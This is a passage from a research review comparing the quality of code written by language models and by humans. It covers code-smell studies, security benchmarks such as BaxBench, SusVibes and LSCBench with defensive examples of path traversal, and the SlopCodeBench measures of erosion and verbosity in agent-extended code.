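Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, found more code smells in programs written by language models than in reference solutions. They used 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and tutorials and half from Stack Overflow, with textbook answers or highly rated posts as the reference solutions. Four models from 2021 to 2023 (Codex, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon-7B) each wrote one program per task. Three analysers found an average of 19.4 rule violations per reference solution. The models' averages ranged from 27.6 for Falcon-7B to 35.8 for Codex, and the mean increase over the reference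 solutions was 63%.

A single rule about indentation accounts for 78% of that increase. It produces 20.7 of the 31.7 violations in the average model program and 11.1 of the 19.4 in the average reference solution. Without it, the model programs have 32% more violations than the reference solutions, rather than 63% more.

Design smells, which concern how code is divided into classes, were 21% more common in the models' programs than in the human reference solutions. One rule, which flags a class that no other code uses, accounts for the whole increase. The models broke it about once per program, while the reference solutions never did. Most of these tasks need only one class, so these violations probably reflect how each file wraps its code more than how well the code is designed. Without that rule, the models had slightly fewer design violations per program than the humans, 3.5 against 3.7.

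Paul and colleagues also compared programs that passed their tests with programs that failed. The passing programs still averaged 30.6 to 35.6 violations, depending on the model, so filtering by tests did not reduce violations to the human level. Passing programs also did not consistently have fewer violations than failing ones. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and Codex. Gemini's failing programs had 11% more violations than its passing ones, and Falcon's had 26% fewer.

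The most common types of code smell in the reference solutions were also the most common in the models' programs. The models may have learned these smells from human code, but the same pattern would appear if some rules flag code more often than others, regardless of who wrote it. An earlier experiment by Siddiq and colleagues, described by Paul and colleagues, provides better evidence. Siddiq and colleagues trained ten small models on three public collections of code and found that the most frequent smells in the collections were also the most frequent in the models' output.

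*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reported a result more favourable to models on contest problems. The study compared Python programs by GPT-4o with human solutions from programming sites, at introductory, interview and competition level. It tested GPT-4o with a plain prompt, with worked examples in the prompt, and after further training on 240 questions and answers. At each level, the human solutions contained between 83% and 95% of all the bugs SonarQube reported. SonarQube estimated that an issue in human code would take about 7 minutes to fix at every level. For GPT-4o with a plain prompt, the estimate rose from 3.8 minutes on introductory problems to 6.1 on competition problems.

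The results for code smells depended on the difficulty of the problem. On introductory problems, the odds of a smell were 3.6 times higher in code GPT-4o wrote from a plain prompt than in human code. On competition problems, human code had more smells in total, but GPT-4o's code had more that SonarQube rates as critical. Critical smells in the plain-prompt code made up 7.4% of all smells found on competition problems, and critical smells in human code made up 5.0%. The paper's warning about difficult problems is based on these critical smells, which are structural faults.

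The comparison has several weaknesses. Each percentage is a group's share of all the issues found at a level, so the percentages are comparable only if the groups contributed similar amounts of code, and the human collection holds several solutions for each question. The analysis also did not require the model's programs to work. When the researchers ran 15 programs from each group, all the human programs passed, but only 8 of the model's passed with a plain prompt and 7 after further training. The further-trained model had the fewest issues of any group at the introductory and competition levels, but a low issue count means little when a program gives wrong answers. With worked examples, 13 of the model's programs passed, but those examples appear to have included human solutions to the same question.

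Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, used 507,044 human-written functions from about 17,000 open-source projects instead of exercises. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B each wrote a version of every function from the original's description. The researchers excluded rules about style, naming and documentation, then counted the functions flagged under at least one remaining rule.

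| Author of the functions | Python, share with a finding | Java, share with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 55.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 62.5% | 27.2% |

Qwen2.5-Coder has the worst result in Python and the best in Java, so neither the models nor the humans did better as a group. They differ more clearly in the kinds of findings. Human-written Java functions triggered rules about complicated control flow, while the models more often left parameters unused or printed debugging messages. In Python, 47% of the human findings come from one rule, which flags code that uses a part of a class that its author marked as internal. Open-source programmers often do this on purpose.

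The models' Python functions were also much shorter, averaging 4.5 to 6.9 lines against 12.7 for the human ones. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added C to the comparison, for a total of 787,562 functions, and again found that the models wrote shorter code. On average the models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Maintainability Index, depending on the language. The researchers don't treat this as better engineering, because shorter code automatically scores higher on the index. They think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and configuration. But neither study ran the functions against tests, so a short function in their data could be either concise or incomplete. The LiveCodeBench sample helps to avoid this problem because it includes only correct programs.

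These short functions are consistent with the finding that stronger models write longer programs. Huang and colleagues compared models with one another on complete contest problems, while the studies of open-source functions compared models with people who knew the rest of the project. It is easier to judge whether models write more code than a task needs when they have to extend that code.

### What the counts leave out

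Most findings in these studies concern minor style issues. In o3's correct solutions to hard LiveCodeBench problems, 82% of Pylint's findings concern conventions such as naming, documentation and layout. Calling a contest program's input `n`, as the problem statement does, hardly affects maintenance, although poorly chosen names can slow readers down. The studies also differ in what they count. Paul and colleagues included indentation, which dominates their results, while Cotroneo and colleagues excluded style altogether.

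A high severity rating does not always mean a serious problem. Molison and colleagues describe a working nine-line program, written by a human, that imports everything from Python's `itertools` library and never uses it. SonarQube rated this as critical, though deleting one line would fix it. Other findings are wrong. Paul and colleagues report that when Li and colleagues had two people check a sample of analyser findings on model-written code, both confirmed only 62.7% of them, and 11.0% were false positives. Comparing models and humans with the same tool removes part of this error, but only if the tool is wrong equally often on both kinds of code.

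These benchmark programs have almost no architecture to analyse. A LiveCodeBench answer is one short program that reads an input and prints a result, and only 68 of the 1,000 tasks that Paul and colleagues used need more than one class. On tasks like these, an analyser can report that a function is too long, but it can't show whether a model puts a new feature in a sensible place, reuses a project's existing code or keeps its components independent. Those choices make up much of what engineers mean by maintainability, and they arise only in larger codebases.

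The models are old as well. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3, Google has replaced Gemini Pro 1.0 and 2.5 Pro, and the versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in these studies also have successors. The most recent model studied is Claude Opus 4.8, which Opus 5.5 has since superseded. Improta and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 600 tasks and found defects in its answers to about two thirds of them. They had picked those tasks from functions on which earlier authors had many issues, so the figure is not a general defect rate, but it does show that the old kinds of fault had not disappeared.

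Finally, these studies did not measure how much maintenance work the warnings lead to. SonarQube calculates its repair times from the issues it detects, and nobody timed a repair or asked a programmer to change one of the programs. A function with five warnings may never need another edit, and the next feature may break an assumption in code that has none. Researchers who follow warnings in live repositories can at least see which ones maintainers choose to fix.

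## Security testing of code that works

Contest programs show almost nothing about security, so other researchers have given models tasks where insecure code could be attacked. Security is in one way easier to test than maintainability, because anyone who knows an attack can try it on the finished program and see whether it works.

### Why functional tests miss vulnerabilities

A functional test checks that a program does what it should when someone uses it as intended. An attacker looks for an input that makes it do something it shouldn't. This Python function returns a report from a folder on a server:

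```python
import os
FOLDER = "/srv/reports"

def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

A typical test suite would request a report that exists and check its contents, then request a missing one and check for an error. The function passes. But a user who asks for `../../etc/passwd` receives the server's list of accounts, because each `..` moves up one folder. Asking for `/etc/passwd` works too, since `os.path.join` drops the folder when the second part is a full path. A safe version works out where the path really leads and refuses anything outside the folder:

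```python
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([path, FOLDER]) != FOLDER:
        raise PermissionError(name)
```

Both versions earn a test-based reward of 1, so the extra lines gain the model nothing.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports uploaded archives of YAML, a text format for data. Kimi wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and wrote its own test with 27 checks, which it expanded to 33 after finding and fixing a problem with corrupt archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi had used the YAML parser's default setting, which creates an object of whatever Java class the uploaded file names, so a stranger can control what code the server loads by uploading a file. Claude Fable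 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's restricted setting and passed all the tests.

### Detectors and attacks

Security researchers sort flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue in which the file-reading flaw above is CWE-22. One way to measure security is to scan a model's code for weaknesses in this catalogue. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, does this with its own static analyser. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completed 80 functions, each from a comment describing what the function should do. The tasks covered four languages and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each pairing, and every task had both a safe and an unsafe solution. Scanning takes little effort, and Veracode has covered more than 150 models. It checks that the code is valid, but its reports don't show how many of the functions do what the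 comments describe.

The other method is to run the program and attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing the server side of a small web application in 28 scenarios, each in 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. One scenario is a calculator. The functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the result is 5. A program can pass this test by running the text through Python's `eval` function. The first attack sends `10**10**10`, a number with about ten billion digits that can use up the server's time and memory. The second sends a command instead of a sum to check whether the server will run it.

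Detectors and attacks can produce very different results. Kadam cites a re-evaluation in which static analysers overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the outputs they counted as secure did not work. Code that does nothing, such as an empty function, can pass an analyser because it has no vulnerabilities. Kadam's own data include a similar case. When Claude Opus 5.5 revised its code in response to an analyser's findings, the share of programs with a security finding fell from 43% to 14%. Its BaxBench score for programs that both worked and were secure rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%, within the margin of error.

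Attack tests can also miss flaws, because they cover only the attacks that someone thought to write. For example, a programmer might protect `read_report` by resolving the path and checking that the result starts with `/srv/reports`. That blocks both requests for the account list, but it lets through `../reports-private/pay.csv`, because the neighbouring folder's name starts with the same characters. This version would pass a security test that tried only `/etc/passwd`.

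Some security tests are also flawed. Wu and colleagues found that many of the tests inherited from an earlier collection checked the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by including particular comments. Five security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

### Scores for working and secure code

Three of the main benchmarks take their tasks from real vulnerabilities. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means asking an agent for software and hardly looking at the code. The researchers searched the history of open-source Python projects for security fixes, went back to the version just before each fix and removed the vulnerable feature. The agent has to write the feature again from a description. On average, 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests then check the result.

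In one task, the agent had to write the function that the web framework Django uses to check passwords. The secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. It worked, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *SecureVibeBench* that the version just before a fix is often much later than the one in which the developer made the mistake. They traced vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects back to the change that introduced them, so that the agent starts from the code the developer had and a similar request. This tracing is hard to do reliably, and only 254 of 4,993 vulnerabilities passed the check, of which 105 became tasks. The benchmark combines both methods of measurement,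 using a known attack program to test whether the original vulnerability is back and the static analyser Semgrep to look for new ones. Because analysers raise false alarms, Chen and colleagues label code with new findings "suspicious" instead of vulnerable, but they don't count it as secure.

LSCBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has three tasks for each of 150 vulnerabilities: fill in a function, write a whole file, and rebuild all or part of a project. The third task requires replacing about 4,100 lines on average.

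| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 web back ends in six languages | 13 current models, tested by Kadam | 26.4% to 58.5% |
| SusVibes | 186 features in Python projects | Four models from 2025, each in three agent programs | 3.8% to 12.9% |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 changes to C and C++ projects | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 23.8% at best |
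| LSCBench | 450 tasks in seven languages | Six models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 16.4% to 25.1% |

Models write working code much more often than code that is both working and secure. On LSCBench, the rates of working code range from 73.6% to 91.3%. On SusVibes, the highest rate was 57.0%, from Claude Sonnet 4 in the agent program SWE-agent, and four fifths of those working solutions were insecure.

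In three of the four benchmarks, each task exists because a human developer once wrote that piece of code insecurely, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest cases. The scores therefore do not estimate how much model-written code is vulnerable. They also cannot show that models are worse than people, because the original developers would have scored zero on security. Scores are higher on BaxBench, where the applications are small and written from scratch.

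### The newest scores on SusVibes

Endor Labs, another company that sells security products, runs commercial agents on SusVibes tasks and publishes a ranking. It uses 200 tasks, minus a few whose security tests require details no one would be likely to guess. Fable 5.1 leads the latest ranking (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*), just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gives the April 2026 result for GPT-5.5. The last two columns of the table below are derived from the first two.

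| Model and agent program | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

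Fable 5.1 produces secure code more than three times as often as Sonnet 4 did, but it also produces working, insecure code on slightly more tasks. Both can increase because it completes many more tasks. A user who accepts any code that passes the functional tests therefore gets about as many vulnerabilities as with Sonnet 4, along with many more secure features.

Security scores depend on the agent program as well as the model. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 29% for secure code in Cursor, about nine points more than in Claude Code.

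Memorization can raise or lower these scores. The fixes are public, so contamination is a risk, as it is on SWE-bench Verified. Endor Labs looks for signs of memorized fixes, has a language model judge each suspicious case, and removes the confirmed ones. This lowers Fable 5.1's security score from 41.3% to 37.4% and Opus 5's from 46.4% to 32.4%, so Opus 5 would lead if memorized fixes counted. The ranking therefore depends partly on a language model's judgement of which fixes were memorized. Models can also reproduce vulnerable code from memory. Wu and colleagues' experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model, and in these Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code word for word, including the flaw.

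### Weaknesses that models avoid and weaknesses they don't

The share of attempts on LSCBench that produced working, secure code differed greatly by type of weakness. Across the six models, it was 34% for memory safety, where the defences are checks that a careful programmer writes anyway, such as making sure that an index lies inside an array. It was 18% for access control and 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. It was 0.7% for information exposure, where a response reveals data it should withhold.

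Wu and colleagues argue that models avoid a vulnerability when the defence is part of writing the code well, and miss it when the defence depends on an unstated policy. For example, a model can't learn which customer fields an API response may contain by being careful with array bounds. A person new to the project might not know either but could ask, whereas the agents in this experiment couldn't because the researchers had switched off the interactive tools.

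Every model completed fewer tasks when it had to rebuild a larger part of the project, but the rate at which it wrote code that was both working and secure stayed level or rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model filling a gap in existing code tends to restore the original, vulnerable design, whereas a model writing a whole module chooses its own checks. Even the most consistent model wrote working and secure code at all three task sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

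The models also fail on different tasks. Fable 5, the best single model, secured 113 of the 450 tasks, but 198 were secured by at least one of the six models and only 19 by all six.

### Is model-written code getting safer?

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Veracode found a similar rate in spring 2026, with security flaws in 45% of samples. It reported no real improvement in two years, although the share of samples with valid syntax had risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, from July, put the flawed share at 44%.

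Kadam reached the opposite conclusion in October. Across thirteen current models, pass rates on recent contest problems had a correlation of 0.97 with BaxBench scores for code that was both working and secure. On SusVibes, security scores also rose with general ability on repository tasks, though the frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten.

Veracode tracks an average over time, while Kadam compares strong and weak models at one point in time. But stronger models tend to be newer, so the results still need reconciling. They could differ for at least three reasons.

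Veracode's average pass rate can rise only a little unless models improve on the two weaknesses they handle worst. Its tasks are divided equally among four weaknesses. In the spring update, models passed 82% of the tasks on SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) and 86% of those on insecure cryptography. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in someone else's browser, and 13% on log injection, in which such text forges entries in a log. If every model became perfect on the first two and stayed the same on the others, the average would be (100 + 100 + 15 + 13) / 4 = 57%. The average also doesn't reflect progress on the many weaknesses Veracode does not test.

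Some models have improved on the two harder weaknesses, cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the top score in July, 68%. Even with perfect scores on the other two weaknesses, it would need to average at least 36% on these two to reach that total. Models that reason before answering scored 56% on average, against 51% for the rest. Veracode's data thus show a weak link between capability and security, but scores have not risen steadily, since some of OpenAI's older GPT-5 reasoning models had already reached 70% to 72%. In the spring figures, the pass rates for the four weaknesses average 49%, although the reported overall rate is 55% and each weakness has the same number of tasks. The breakdown may cover a different set of models, in which case small changes in the overall rate mean little.

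The second reason is that BaxBench's joint score counts only programs that both work and are secure. Suppose half of a weak model's programs work and 90% of a strong model's do, and half of the working programs are secure in each case. The joint score rises from 25% to 45%, although the strong model's working code is no more secure. Stronger models fail fewer functional tests, so part of the rise that Kadam found must come from this effect.

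Finally, detectors and attacks can give different results when used to compare the same models. Kadam also ran an analyser on Python programs by four of the models. It flagged 42.7% of the programs by Claude Opus 5.5 and 44.9% of those by gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model. Both figures are close to Veracode's. The two models were much further apart on BaxBench, where Opus 5.5 scored 58.5% and gpt-oss-120b 26.4%. Opus 5.5 had a third fewer security findings per 1,000 lines, so the share of programs flagged may understate its advantage because its programs are longer, as happened with the static analysis of contest solutions. The tasks also differed, so it is impossible to say how much of the contrast comes from the method of measurement. The use of agents does not explain the contrast, because Veracode and Kadam's BaxBench runs both tested models without an agent program.

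There is good evidence that more capable models produce more code that is both working and secure. It is less clear whether their working code is safer. The secure share on SusVibes doubled between Claude Sonnet 4 and Fable 5.1, but the task sets, agent programs and prompts also changed. Zhao and colleagues compared models more strictly, using only tasks that all four of their models had solved. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% for its stronger successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison covers few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than a fifth of the 186. Veracode and Endor Labs both have a commercial interest in low scores, but scores were also low on the noncommercial university benchmarks.

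### Security reminders in the prompt

Most of these benchmarks describe only what the software should do, since many users never mention security. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with one added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, but only from 18.0% to 19.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models completed about as many tasks with the added sentence as without it.

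Hints helped Claude Sonnet 4 less on SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues told it which type of weakness to avoid, its score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or from about 22 tasks to 28. When it first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, its score rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. It picked seven types per task on average and still often missed the right one. Zhao and colleagues think that a model may neglect ordinary requirements when it focuses on security.

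The two experiments' results differ partly because of their designs. The baseline prompt on SusVibes already contained a general security reminder, so Zhao and colleagues measured only what a more specific hint added. Endor Labs' prompt also asks agents to follow good security practice, so Fable 5.1 scored 37.4% with a reminder. The models Wu and colleagues tested are also about a year newer and may have more knowledge to apply when reminded.

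Three of the four models gained 15 to 21 points from one sentence, so they could write safer code than they did by default. This fits the claim that test-based training does not reward quality. Wu and colleagues suggest that the focus on passing tests may be responsible, but they did not compare any model before and after such training.

A reminder also works only where the model can infer the defence. The three models that improved with the reminder scored about 50% on memory safety, file paths and unsafe parsing of uploaded data. Scores on information exposure and request forgery stayed low because the reminder didn't specify which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

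## Verbosity, over-engineering and what happens when agents extend their own code

Code can work, resist attack and still contain far more than the task needs. Whoever changes the program next has to read the extra code and keep it consistent with the rest. Code is verbose when it takes more lines than its job requires, and over-engineered when it has structure that the job doesn't call for. This function checks whether a library book is overdue:

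```python
def is_late(due, today):
    return today > due
```

An over-engineered version might look like this:

```python
def _compare_dates(first, second):
    """Compare two dates."""
    return first > second

def is_late(due, today=None, strict=True):
    """Check whether something is late."""
    # Check that the dates are valid
    if due is None or today is None:
        return False
    # Compare the dates
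    result = _compare_dates(today, due)
    if result:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

Both versions pass any test that supplies two dates, but the second has 14 lines of code and comments instead of two. Its comments repeat the code below them, and only one function uses the helper. Nobody asked for the `strict` option, which does nothing, and the last four lines return a value that `result` already holds. In larger projects, over-engineering also includes compatibility layers that keep an old interface working after nothing uses it, and edits to files unrelated to the task.

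A static analyser can detect a needless `else` but not an unrequested option such as `strict`, because that depends on what the user asked for. There is therefore much more research on duplication and clumsy control flow than on unrequested features.

### Small programs and human solutions

Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code*, sorted the faults in 492 Python programs into 19 types. Three small models wrote the programs for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. GPT-4o-mini suggested faults, and two researchers then labelled the programs themselves. In a survey, 58 programmers and researchers rated how important it was to fix each type, from 1 to 5. These are the types that involve excess code:

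| Type of excess | Share of programs | Importance of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary `else` | 17.5% | 2.59 |
| Repeated steps | 5.3% | 3.05 |
| Unnecessary conditional block | 3.1% | 2.78 |
| Duplicated code | 2.4% | 3.02 |
| Steps that don't affect the result | 2.4% | 3.03 |
| Duplicated comments | 1.2% | 2.10 |

The most common type is among those that respondents cared about least. Duplicated code worried them more but was rare, perhaps because a single short function leaves little room for it. Over a third of the programs in the sample had no meaningful logic or got every requirement wrong.

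Models sometimes write shorter programs than humans do. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, compared correct Python programs by seven models with the reference solutions in HumanEval+. The models' programs typically had fewer lines but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity, which is possible because one line can contain several decisions. But Claude 3's programs were both shorter and less complex, probably because it called library functions instead of writing out the logic.

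The result also depends on the programming language and on whether the comparison includes failed programs. In *ScenEval* (2024), generated solutions were on average over 14 lines shorter than the references, but the correct ones tended to be longer and more complex. *PROBE* (2026) found generated code simpler than the reference solutions in every language tested except Python, the only language that Dou and colleagues used.

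*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in whole repositories. Agents had to make an old version of a Python project behave like a later one. On the tasks they completed, all 20 models tended to change fewer lines than the human developers had. Fifteen models did better than the humans on Pylint's style checks, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues conclude that the humans used their extra lines for abstraction and modular design.

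The difference in length is weak evidence for that conclusion. The agents had instructions to make only necessary changes, while the human versions contain months of development that the tests may not fully cover. An agent could therefore change fewer lines even if it usually writes verbose code.

### A benchmark in which agents extend their own code

In all these comparisons, the model writes a program from a fixed description or starts from code that people have maintained. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on extending their own code. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality code produced in bulk.) The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. For each problem, the agent writes a program at the first checkpoint, then receives a new specification at each later one and has to extend that program. The files carry over, but the conversation does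 not, so the agent has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers exact and pattern-based text search in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

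The specifications describe only what the program should do when someone runs it, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests. The program passes a checkpoint only if it passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones, so one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint can make it fail all the later ones.

### The formulas for erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. The formula first gives each function a mass:

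mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and two 25-line functions with a complexity of 5 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25. Erosion is therefore 200/250 = 0.80.

Erosion measures how concentrated the complexity is, not how much there is in total. If a programmer split the large function into four, each with a complexity of 5 or 6, erosion would drop to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions.

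Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a rule or belong to a duplicated block / all lines

The researchers measured verbosity as the share of a program's lines that match one of their 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as variables used only once, or belong to a duplicated block. A line that does both counts once. If 60 lines of a 200-line program match a rule, 50 belong to a duplicated block and 20 do both, verbosity is (60 + 50 − 20)/200 = 0.45.

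### How the programs changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, telling each one only to satisfy the specification and keep track of the packages it used. The table shows five of them and the human repositories used for comparison. "New tests only" leaves out tests from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints passed | Passed on new tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
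| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 473 human repositories | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (a trajectory is one agent's run through one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7 over the course of a problem, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

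Claude Opus 4.7's work on a problem called "forge" shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, the program's main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it read the command-line options with a parser from Python's standard library. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. Opus had dropped the parser and handled each of seven options with its own pair of nearly identical branches, though a helper function would have removed much of the repetition here.

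Most of the growth in verbosity came from this kind of copying. Duplication grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of lines matching the 137 rules grew by only 0.3%. Abbassi and colleagues studied single functions, where they could hardly have seen this growth.

### Is the human comparison fair?

The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, 2.0 and 2.3 times the human averages. However, the human averages come from established open-source projects, not from programmers attempting the same 36 problems, and the agents' programs were new and fairly small.

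Program size alone could explain part of the difference in erosion. In the worked example, one large function gives a three-function program an erosion of 0.80. If the same function were in a project with 100 of the small functions, erosion would be 200/2,700, or 0.07. Command-line tools also need code that chooses among many options, and such code tends to have branching functions even when people write it.

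Two results suggest that size is not the whole explanation. Human projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, had about the same erosion as the most popular ones (0.33 and 0.37), although stars are a poor measure of size. The agents' programs also became more eroded as they grew, which is stronger evidence because adding small functions would have lowered their erosion.

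The verbosity rules may catch agents' habits better than human ones, because Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on wasteful code they had observed and on complaints on social media. This makes the 2.3-fold difference hard to interpret. It affects the upward trend less, because nearly all of that trend comes from duplication. Duplication is not always careless, though, and the Transformers library, which keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, scores 0.45, about the same as the average agent.

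Human code deteriorates too. Verbosity rose over time in 68% of the repositories, compared with 75.5% for the agents, although erosion rose in only 53%. Per step, the agents' verbosity grew about seven times as fast and their erosion five times as fast. But a step for an agent is one new specification, while a step for a repository is the gap between two of up to 30 commits (saved changes) sampled from its whole history, which could contain a day's work or a year's.

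The benchmark shows that these agents' programs usually get worse by both measures as the agents extend them. To find out whether human programmers would do better, researchers would have to give them the same specifications, one at a time, and the same instruction to do only what each specification requires.

### Asking for cleaner code

The plain instruction may encourage quick work, so Orlanski and colleagues tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which tells the agent to group related functions and avoid oversized ones. It also lists habits to avoid, including unusual defensive checks, single-use variables, needless comments, trivial wrappers and long chains of conditions. The paper's summary figures for this experiment are inconsistent, so the table gives the individual scores.

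| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed | Passed on new tests only | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 23.5% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
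| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

The prompt cut erosion by between a third and more than half, and verbosity by between a quarter and a third. With it, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored below the human average for erosion. As with the security reminders, the models could evidently write better-structured code than they did by default. Some of the gain was predictable, because the prompt names several habits that the formulas penalise.

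The prompt mostly improved the agents' initial code and did not stop the code from getting worse as they extended it. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. A second prompt, which made the agent plan before coding, reduced erosion and verbosity less than the first did.

The anti-slop prompt's effect on correctness is uncertain. GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the prompt and 29 without it, but GPT-5.3 Codex passed the same number either way. The paper lists only one run for each combination of model and prompt, and a single early mistake can cause several checkpoints to fail, so chance could explain much of GPT-5.5's drop.

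### Newer models

Kadam also ran SlopCodeBench on the thirteen current models and found that stronger models wrote code with much less erosion. Erosion had a correlation of −0.97 with the pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository tasks. The relationship is far weaker in the earlier results from Orlanski and colleagues' 15 models, where erosion had a correlation of only about −0.3 with the share of checkpoints where the main functions worked. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on that share (65.8% and 66.8%), yet had much higher erosion. Kadam's set includes several weak open models that passed only 10% to 18% of the DeepSWE tasks, and such a wide range of ability tends to strengthen a correlation.

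Other results show that newer models do not automatically write well-structured code. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. In one set of runs, the agent received general instructions, but no measurements, each time it changed the code. Final erosion was 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. Without the instructions, it was higher for every model, by 0.13 to 0.38. The difference was largest for Haiku, whose erosion was about 0.43 without them. Comparisons of models on this measure therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

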